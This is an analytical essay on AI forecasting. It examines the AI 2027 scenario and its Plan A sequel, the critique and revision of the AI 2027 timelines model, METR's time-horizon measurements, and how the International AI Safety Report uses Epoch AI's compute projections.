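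The Centre for Future Generations exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team and took early ideas from *What 2026 Looks Like*. It also joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, where researchers from several civil society groups met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios. These exchanges probably improved the drafts. But when two of the scenarios agree, for example on the importance of automated AI research, their agreement is weaker evidence than if their writers had worked independently.

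### Readers in government

In May 2025 the *New York Times* published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Later that month, Vice-President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Vance is the most senior official known to have done so.

Evidence about other readers in government is thinner. Congressional staffers have played the wargame, though that doesn't show how many read the story. Senator Bernie Sanders has interviewed Kokotajlo. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Tremlett (2026) thought in *AI 2040* that the interview would have been less likely without *AI 2027*. Tremlett also guessed that politicians' staff read such scenarios and that writing them makes people more likely to be hired as advisers. These examples are evidence that the story got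 attention in government, but they don't show that it changed any policy.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project's announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt joined as a co-author. Alexander contributed less than before and wasn't listed as one, but he described the plan at length in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

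By the rules of the story, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The plan therefore has to work even if China tries to evade it. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips. It calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to build an AI dangerous enough to give it a decisive advantage, which is one reason the pause can't last forever.

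In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres, and use them for alignment research. Economic growth pays for a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. More than a dozen supplements give the details. The team moved its ideas on dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it worried they would put off policymakers in Washington.

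Filan suggested that the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* forecast what governments would do and relied on luck with alignment, while the new scenario would do roughly the reverse. Lifland, speaking before the new scenario's release, agreed. The writers never said that the United States would behave this well, so pointing out that it's unlikely to doesn't refute the scenario. A commenter under the announcement still thought they should have spelled out their political assumptions, and asked in particular why a government that feared superintelligence would leave the AI companies in private hands.

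Plan A also gives up one of the main arguments for *AI 2027*, that people could check later who was right. If no deal with China ever happens, that won't show that the plan was bad. People can still test the conditional claims in the supplements, such as whether inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips.

Extra detail lowers a plan's odds too, because each added step can fail. But a government can try to improve those odds, for example by paying for better inspection technology, whereas the reader of a forecast can only note that they are low. The extra detail helps officials see which steps need work. They would also need to know how likely each step is to fail, but the story assumes success at the largest step, which is getting the United States to choose the plan and stick to it.

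## The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model

The *AI 2027* team published the code for its timelines model along with the story. In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal criticized the model in detail, in an article almost as long as the team's own write-up. The argument that followed is a good test of what an explicit model does for a report. If the model produces the conclusion, as Cotra's did, an error in it changes the conclusion. If the authors use it to check something they already believe, they lose one reason for believing it when an error is found. The model could also have no effect on what the authors think and only make readers take them more seriously.

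### How METR measures time horizons

The timelines model relies on the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in early 2025. METR paid skilled people to do software and research tasks, and used the average time of those who succeeded as the length of each task. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results, relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter because an AI succeeds that reliably only on easier tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

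These are human working times. An AI with a one-hour horizon might finish an hour-long task in a few minutes.

METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though only a few models support the faster rate. Such long, fairly steady trends are rare in measures of what AI can do, as opposed to how much computing power goes into it. But the horizon is hard to relate to real jobs, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much of a programmer's work lacks. The human testers also failed many of the tasks, and by the same measure their own horizon was only about 90 minutes.

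METR's tasks are also becoming too easy for the newest models. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and even after it updated its tasks in January, there were relatively few that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

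### The original model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do all the coding of the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and efficiently enough that 5% of the company's computing power can run 30 copies for every human engineer. The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend until the 80% horizon is long enough for such a system.

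| Input (80% interval in brackets) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doubling time stays constant (exponential) | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time (superexponential) | 45% | 40% |
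| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |

The horizons are measured in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. The program draws a value for each input, calculates the date, and repeats this many times. It also subtracts about a month, because companies have better models than they have released, and speeds up progress in the later years, because AI will be helping with the research by then.

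Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complicated method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also created. It then adds the time needed to close several gaps between that test and real work, such as handling huge codebases and working without quick feedback. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months, while estimates by professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to about 75.

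The simpler method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The other method gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then adjusted for factors outside the models, such as politics, and arrived at 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. Lifland's final forecast was therefore two to three years later than his models' medians.

### A curve with a fixed end date

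The superexponential option has a strange property. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 6 months, 5.4, 4.86 and so on. The total time for n doublings is:

6 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 60 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at exactly that point. The starting horizon isn't in the formula, so it doesn't affect this date. It does slightly affect when the horizon reaches any particular finite length, as the table shows for one working year.

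| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 6 | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 78 | 45 |
| 1 second | 23 | 137 | 55 |
| 1 nanosecond | 53 | 316 | 59.8 |

An AI that starts a trillion times worse than one with a 15-minute time horizon arrives about 20 years later on the ordinary exponential curve, but 15 months later on the superexponential curve.

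With the 4.5-month doubling time in the actual model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, before counting any speedup from AI research assistants. The superexponential curve also obscures how much the two forecasters disagreed. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's, but their dates are less than eight months apart on this curve, compared with more than two years on the exponential curve.

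### What titotal found

Titotal thought a curve like this needed strong evidence, and went through the reasons given for it. One was that METR's trend had recently sped up, but the speedup was based on a few models and fits many other curves. Another was that a two-month task isn't much harder than a one-month task, whereas going from one day to two takes new skills. Titotal doubted this for language models, which can learn short tasks from plenty of tutorials and examples but have far fewer for year-long projects. A third was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that this, if true, would mean progress had been slower than it looked. Lifland and Jurkovic also hadn't explained why each doubling should take 10% less time, or treated that figure as uncertain, although it was among the most influential in the model.

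Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the horizon is infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other. Titotal also presented, without endorsing any, six stories about the future, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

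Other complaints were about differences between the write-up and the code. The write-up describes fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI will match the best humans, but the code instead uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves. Titotal first called the description a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought it would mislead readers. Members of the *AI 2027* team also shared a graph from the project's website as its prediction, though the model hadn't generated it. The graph's caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%.

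Titotal's best test was to run the model's equation for AI's help with research back to 2022. This implied that algorithmic progress had sped up by about two thirds since then, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making it 3–30% faster.

### The reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that the graph didn't represent the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and conceded that the RE-Bench step could perhaps be removed. The team paid titotal $500 under its bounty scheme. But Lifland still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. He said that anyone who accepted the rest of the model should give it more than a 10% chance, even if they were confident that horizons wouldn't grow superexponentially on their own. He first wrote that he didn't expect the critique to move his median significantly, but later edited the reply to say that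 it might.

He also said the team hadn't had time to look closely at titotal's section on AI's help with research. The most important coding error turned out to be there. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder will make it 8.5 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The program instead interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06. In December 2025 they added a note admitting the bug and estimating that it had made the model's median about nine months too early.

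Titotal had seen a symptom of the same bug when running the model backwards. The multiplier fell below 1, which Titotal blamed on a badly chosen equation. With the intended formula, the multiplier can never fall below 1, however far back the program runs, so AI's help could account for a speedup of at most 10% since 2022. As an outsider, Titotal could run this test only because the code was public.

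### Are bad models better than none?

Titotal offered no alternative model, and advised people to make plans that would still work if AI developed in very unexpected ways. In the discussion that followed, one commenter asked which less flawed model people should use for major life decisions. Lifland similarly defended the model as the "least bad" one available, and thought publishing it let others see his reasoning and improve on it.

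This argument is partly right. Everyone who plans a career or a research budget makes some guess about dates, and a plan meant to suit every possible date may not work well for any of them. But a flawed model helps only if its users know how far to trust it, and the original write-up had no prominent warning about how many inputs were guesses. Lifland said he had hesitated to add one because it might make people outside his circle dismiss the forecast completely, but he added it in December.

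Another commenter thought the model was reasonable support for the claim that people shouldn't rule out 2027, but far too weak to justify charities moving much of their money towards preparing for that year. That seems right, and it fits titotal's six stories, most of which also gave dates within ten years.

### Where the authors' beliefs came from

Some readers thought that criticizing the model missed the point. One argued that the team already had reasons to expect very capable AI soon, and used the model only to check that the dates were consistent with existing trends. A more critical reader suspected that the team had tuned the inputs until the output matched their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do this, but had probably done it to some extent. He added that the number of free choices in the model was a reason to distrust the forecast.

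The AI Futures Project has since published a history of both men's median dates for AGI. Kokotajlo set his at 2027 in December 2022, more than two years before the model came out, and moved it to 2028 in February 2025. He credited the gaps argument for the change, though he suspected that other AI news had made him receptive to it.

Lifland's dates followed the model more closely. In mid-2024 his median was 2035. It fell to 2032 that December, after early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI did better on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. By July 2025 it had risen to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, and in November he moved it to 2035 based on the first results from a new version.

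The model helped Lifland reach his conclusion, although he never simply adopted its output. Kokotajlo used it mostly as a mild check. The unused RE-Bench curve comes closest to decoration. The original supplement didn't give either man's earlier dates, so its readers couldn't have told these uses apart.

### Later, then sooner

Lifland had started revising the model before titotal's article appeared. In May 2025, after comments from another outsider, Peter Johnson, he made the chance of superexponential growth rise with the horizon and treated the 10% figure as uncertain. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Together the changes moved his medians from August 2027 to February 2029 with the simpler method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the other.

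In December the team replaced both methods with a single model, described in *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). The model still extends METR's trend, but it also simulates computing power, staff and experiments. After the coding stage, it tracks AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

The new model's date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's. With Lifland's central inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of the change came from repairing the model rather than from developments in AI since April. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated, partly because of the bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about one year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments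 need. New estimates of the inputs added the remaining year, about seven months of it because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

Kokotajlo noticed that the new dates clashed with his intuition but mostly went with the model, so by then he was using it for more than checking his beliefs. The dates still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When he switched to exponential growth and kept his other inputs, the date for full coding automation moved five years later, to 2034.

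METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used 8 parameters, compared with the 33 METR counted in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. This shows that a forecaster can get dates in the early 2030s with far fewer parameters, but it doesn't confirm the AI Futures Project's forecast, because the two models forecast different milestones.

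The next revision, in April 2026, moved the forecasts earlier instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its whole staff of human programmers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time most of the reasons were new evidence. METR's updated measurements showed faster growth, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone could bring the date forward by up to six months.

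### From time horizons to uplift

By August 2026 the team had decided that time horizons were a poor basis for the forecast. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people still disagreed about the superexponential curve. The team therefore added two more ways to estimate the date and took a weighted average of all three. One new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

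In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the required uplift is 32, the full model's median, the date is less than four months later.

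Unlike the superexponential curve, this method is sensitive to its starting point. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. Starting from that value would take 44 months and push the date into 2030. But uplift is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment, programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

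Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, though he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but he chose all the inputs with the same general view of AI in mind. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own inputs. The team also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown, so they aren't fully comparable with earlier ones. In late November, this was still the latest timelines update on the AI Futures Project's blog.

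### Grading the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their story itself with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved relative to the story, with 100% meaning on pace and 50% meaning half as fast. They averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories, and got about 65%. They did this because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of the 15 would have been 75%.

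They turned the grade into new dates by stretching the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff delays the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Some predictions were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the story, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Others were less accurate. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the story put the leader three to nine months ahead. Research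 uplift also scored badly, mainly because the team had started with too high an estimate. In comments under the grading, the AI Futures Project said that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had thought uplift was at the beginning, which arguably made the grade too harsh.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates (1.04 times the pace), but much slower than in the graph titotal had objected to (0.66 times the pace).

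In August 2026 the team raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it averaged them. It had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, so not all of the rise reflects faster progress. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, as measured by a survey. The team also thought that China, unlike in the story, had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and that American companies' security was worse than the story described.

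So far, events have broadly moved in the direction the story predicted, but a little more slowly. The grades are weak evidence about the superexponential curve, though, because it hasn't had time to diverge much from the competing curves. With the original model's 15-minute starting horizon and 4.5-month doubling time, and ignoring AI's help with research, the exponential curve gives an 80% horizon of about 6 hours at the end of 2026, and the superexponential curve gives about 16 hours. By September 2028, they give 160 hours and nearly 7,000 working years. That difference would be obvious if it could still be measured, but METR's measurements already become unreliable at 16 hours. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and test on people.

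## The International AI Safety Report: a synthesis that borrows other people's models

When titotal found faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model, its authors could fix them because they had built the model. Governments have instead sponsored evidence syntheses, which summarise existing research and build no models of their own. The most prominent one on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. To check one of its projections, a reader has to go to the cited source, which for computing power is usually Epoch AI.

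The writers also make no specific policy recommendations, though they give some general advice that doesn't commit governments to any particular law. In the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call contingency planning for several scenarios "essential" and tell regulators to consider rules that can adapt to changes in the pace of AI.

### From Bletchley to the second full report

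In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the participating countries agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides much of its secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that the government's agreement to give the scientists complete independence had been important to him.

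| Date | Edition | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | AI Seoul Summit |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris AI Action Summit, the following month |
| October 2025 | First key update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| November 2025 | Second key update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full report | India AI Impact Summit |

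The three longer editions were each scheduled to come out in time for a diplomatic summit. No further edition or update appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Both full reports cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but the second has a narrower scope. The 2025 report had sections on 13 kinds of risk. The 2026 report dropped six (bias, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright) and added one on human autonomy, which leaves eight. Bengio and colleagues call these eight "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

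Their first reason was that a report like theirs is most useful where scientific understanding is thinnest. Their second was that they wanted to complement a new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. That report covers seven areas, including human rights, democracy, the environment and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). It also covers security, the economy and the direction of AI progress, so the two reports still overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

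The narrower scope makes the synthesis more dependent on other people's models. Researchers can study bias in existing systems, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

### Where "3,000 times" comes from

In their chapter on AI capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues write that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today (five years of fivefold growth, or 5^5 = 3,125).

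The growth rate comes from two Epoch AI pages. In a running list of trends, Epoch AI now puts growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The 2024 article *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends "4-5x/year" as a summary of several estimates. The table shows what each rate would mean if it continued for five years.

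| Models, up to May 2024 | Growth per year (90% interval) | Five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 1,200 times (700–2,100) |
| Ten largest at any time, since 2010 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 4,200 times (2,800–6,000) |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown around 2018 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 1,300 times (600–2,800) |
| Ten largest language models, since mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 3,100 times (300–21,000) |

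The third row leaves out two AlphaGo game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute. With them included, growth after 2018 was only 3.3-fold a year, or about 400-fold over five years. Epoch AI preferred to exclude them but wasn't confident in its account of the slowdown.

So 3,000 times is a fair central figure for language models, which matter most here. But even Epoch AI's narrower current interval gives a range of 1,000 to 7,800 times. Bengio and colleagues kept the words "about" and "roughly" and the condition that the trend continues, but left out the intervals, the slowdown and the lower half of "4-5x".

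### What "technically feasible" covers

Bengio and colleagues also judge that compute could keep growing "at current rates" until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits on chips or energy. They cite Epoch AI's 2024 study of power, chips, data and latency, but that study tested fourfold growth, not fivefold.

Six years of fourfold annual growth would lead to the training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI found likely to be feasible, while fivefold growth would lead to 8 × 10^29. With the efficiency gains Epoch AI expected, the larger run would need about 23 GW of power. That is within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 45 GW for the best-supplied company, but nearly three times its central estimate of 8 GW. The 2026 report's judgement may still be right, and in 2025 Epoch AI again found that existing trends could continue. But the study the report cites for this judgement supports a slower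 growth rate than the one the report gives just before it.

The same chapter contains three other multiples for 2030. The next table converts each into the size of a training run so that they can be compared. It takes GPT-4 as 2 × 10^25 FLOP and today's largest known run as 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

| Multiple in the 2026 report | Starting point | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
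|---|---|---|
| 125 times, "without hitting hard limits" | Today's largest run | 6 × 10^28 |
| 3,000 times, if the trend continues | Today's largest run | 1.5 × 10^30 |
| 10,000 times, at existing growth rates | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 100,000 times, as far as chip production allows | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^30 |

Part of the mismatch comes from the starting point. Bengio and colleagues say only that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying that by 3,000 gives 3 × 10^29, close to the total implied by the 10,000-fold figure. The 125-fold figure fits neither. It equals three years of fivefold growth, but the chapter doesn't explain why it would stop after three. For chips, Epoch AI's central estimate was about 45,000 times GPT-4, with a range of 5,000 to 300,000. The 2026 report gives only one figure, about twice that central estimate.

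The chapter's figures on data are also hard to reconcile. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10^13 tokens of high-quality text, but Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens in 2024. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^13 tokens would be enough for a training run of only 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth to 2030 would therefore depend on lower-quality text, repeated text, images, video or AI-generated data. The chapter discusses several of these but doesn't estimate how much compute they would support.

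An explicit model makes such mismatches easier to notice. In Cotra's report, the starting point, the growth rate and the result are part of one calculation, so changing one changes the others. A synthesis can take each figure from a different study with its own baseline, with no shared calculation to keep them consistent.

Bengio and colleagues keep some of their sources' ranges: 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run in 2030, and 10% to 40% for the share of the world's AI chips that one company might own. They also report that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, though the evidence can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. But they write that progress at the upper end of that range would let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Four years of sixfold improvement would reduce the compute needed about 1,300 times. A reduction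 of 10 to 100 times fits two- to threefold improvement a year, the lower half of the range, so regulators who rely on that sentence would underestimate how quickly small developers might catch up.

Epoch AI had mostly set aside whether investors would pay for such large training runs, but Bengio and colleagues call this question a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain.

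In the first full report, published in January 2025, Bengio and his co-authors projected that, if recent trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much training compute as those of 2023. Epoch AI's 2024 study implies the same multiple, from GPT-4 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Bengio and his co-authors again kept the condition but left the wide range around each of Epoch AI's four constraints out of the headline figure. Of the figures in the 2026 report, the 10,000-fold increase agrees best with its source.

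The report leaves out more of a model when the model has no headline number. Bengio and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson's work on the software intelligence explosion as a reason to think AI research could speed itself up, and again when they say there is very little evidence about this. Both citations are fair, but the chapter omits the parameter r, which determines whether progress speeds up or fades. An official can learn from the chapter that a feedback loop is possible, but not what someone would have to measure to find out whether it would happen.

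### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sets out to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do nothing or cause harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

METR's experiment with programmers is a good example of slow evidence. The 2026 report cites its finding that AI made the programmers 19% slower, but the tools tested were about a year old by the time the report appeared. The experiment was careful, and the newer tools didn't exist when it was run.

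AI companies faced a version of the dilemma in 2025, when they tested whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards. The companies couldn't prove that the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out. They added the safeguards without waiting for more evidence, and could relax them later if the worry proved unfounded.

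One objection to the dilemma is that it doesn't help anyone decide, because it leaves out how likely and how serious each mistake is. A government that wants to regulate and one that wants to wait can both quote it. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would fully prevent a harm costing $100 billion, it is worth paying for when the chance of the harm is above 1%. Open Philanthropy tried to estimate such probabilities, but the dilemma alone doesn't give officials a number to use in this calculation.

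Second, it can make late evidence seem unavoidable, when governments can get evidence sooner, for example by making developers disclose test results and report incidents. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that developers have reasons to withhold important information. Part of the delay is therefore a result of policy, and a government can pay for better evidence while it decides about stricter rules.

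Meeting the first objection would require something the writers had no mandate to provide. Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on the report, and those countries would value the costs of acting and waiting differently. Bengio and colleagues claim only to ease the dilemma, by setting out what researchers know and listing the gaps. The second objection applies more to the name than to the report, which includes incident reporting among the ways to manage risk. The idea also corrects the common mistake of treating a lack of evidence about a new system as evidence that it is safe.

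The UN panel's press release uses a more one-sided version. As Xinhua reported it, good AI policy depends on scientific evidence, which may become clear only after the chance to act has passed. This mentions the risk of waiting but not the risk of acting too early, so it reads more like an argument for early action.

### The cost of delay

A synthesis can also go out of date before it is published. Work on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard problems in programming, mathematics and science. It also did well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front, asking readers of the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote them.

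The second report had a similar problem with METR's time horizons. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success. They used METR's doubling time of seven months to project that AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Four months later, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cited a METR figure of 12 hours.

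At 50% success, the rise is about fivefold, from 2.5 hours in the 2026 report to 12 hours. The apparent 24-fold jump compares figures for different success rates. At one doubling every seven months, a fivefold rise should have taken 16 months, but it took much less. The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results on 20 February 2026, 17 days after the report came out.

The comparison can also be made by estimating an 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. In the 2026 report, the 50% horizon is five or six times the 80% horizon. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be a little over two hours. It may well be shorter, because uncertainty about how long tasks take people tends to push measured 80% horizons down and the best models' 50% horizons up, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). So the projection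 of "several hours by 2027" was too slow, but by much less than the 24-fold comparison suggests.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR first reported about 14.5 hours and then corrected it, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. METR also thought that allowing for uncertain task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. That range would put the figure between about 5 and 12 hours. The Government Office for Science gave no range, but warned that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability.

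METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, five days before the second full report, introduced new tasks and revised the estimates for 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend got steeper. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old doubling time. Metavert reports METR's later estimate that time horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

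This matters more for the later dates. Starting from 30 minutes in December 2025, the 80% horizon reaches a 40-hour working week in August 2029 if it doubles every seven months, or in March 2028 if it doubles every 129 days.

Some evidence of the faster rate was available before the report was finished. The *International AI Safety Report*'s first key update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies a doubling at least every four and a half months. Using the slower rate was defensible, because only a few models supported METR's finding of faster growth since 2024, and the 80% horizon had risen from under 10 minutes to about 30 in a year, which fits a seven-month doubling fairly well. But a second projection at the faster rate would have taken one more sentence, and it would have warned officials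 that AI might manage the multi-day tasks more than a year earlier.

AISI, which houses part of the report's secretariat, estimated in November 2025 that the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks was eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later roughly halved that estimate, and noted that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had since done much better than even the faster trend.

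Bengio introduced the key updates because, as he wrote in the foreword to the first, the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes happening within weeks. The updates are shorter and cover only the areas that have changed most. The second came less than six weeks after the first and is dated 25 November 2025 on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Second key update*, 2025).

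Updates shorten the wait between editions, but the sources have their own delays. The 2026 report includes research published before December 2025, about two months before its own publication, but many of its borrowed numbers were much older. Epoch AI's article on growth in compute used data up to May 2024, Epoch's feasibility study also dates from 2024, and the seven-month doubling time comes from a March 2025 paper. The Government Office for Science had a more recent figure for task length, partly because it got the figure directly from METR. It cited the 2026 report for more general statements about what AI can do.

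More frequent updates would still help, if they continued. About eight and a half months passed between the first full report and the first key update. By early December 2026, ten months had passed since the second full report.

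## How uncertainty is stated: probabilities, words and scenarios

Bengio and colleagues often left out the uncertainty ranges when they used Epoch AI's figures on computing power in the *International AI Safety Report*. They had hardly any figures to use on whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. Researchers, forecasters and government offices have all written about this question, and they express their uncertainty in very different ways.

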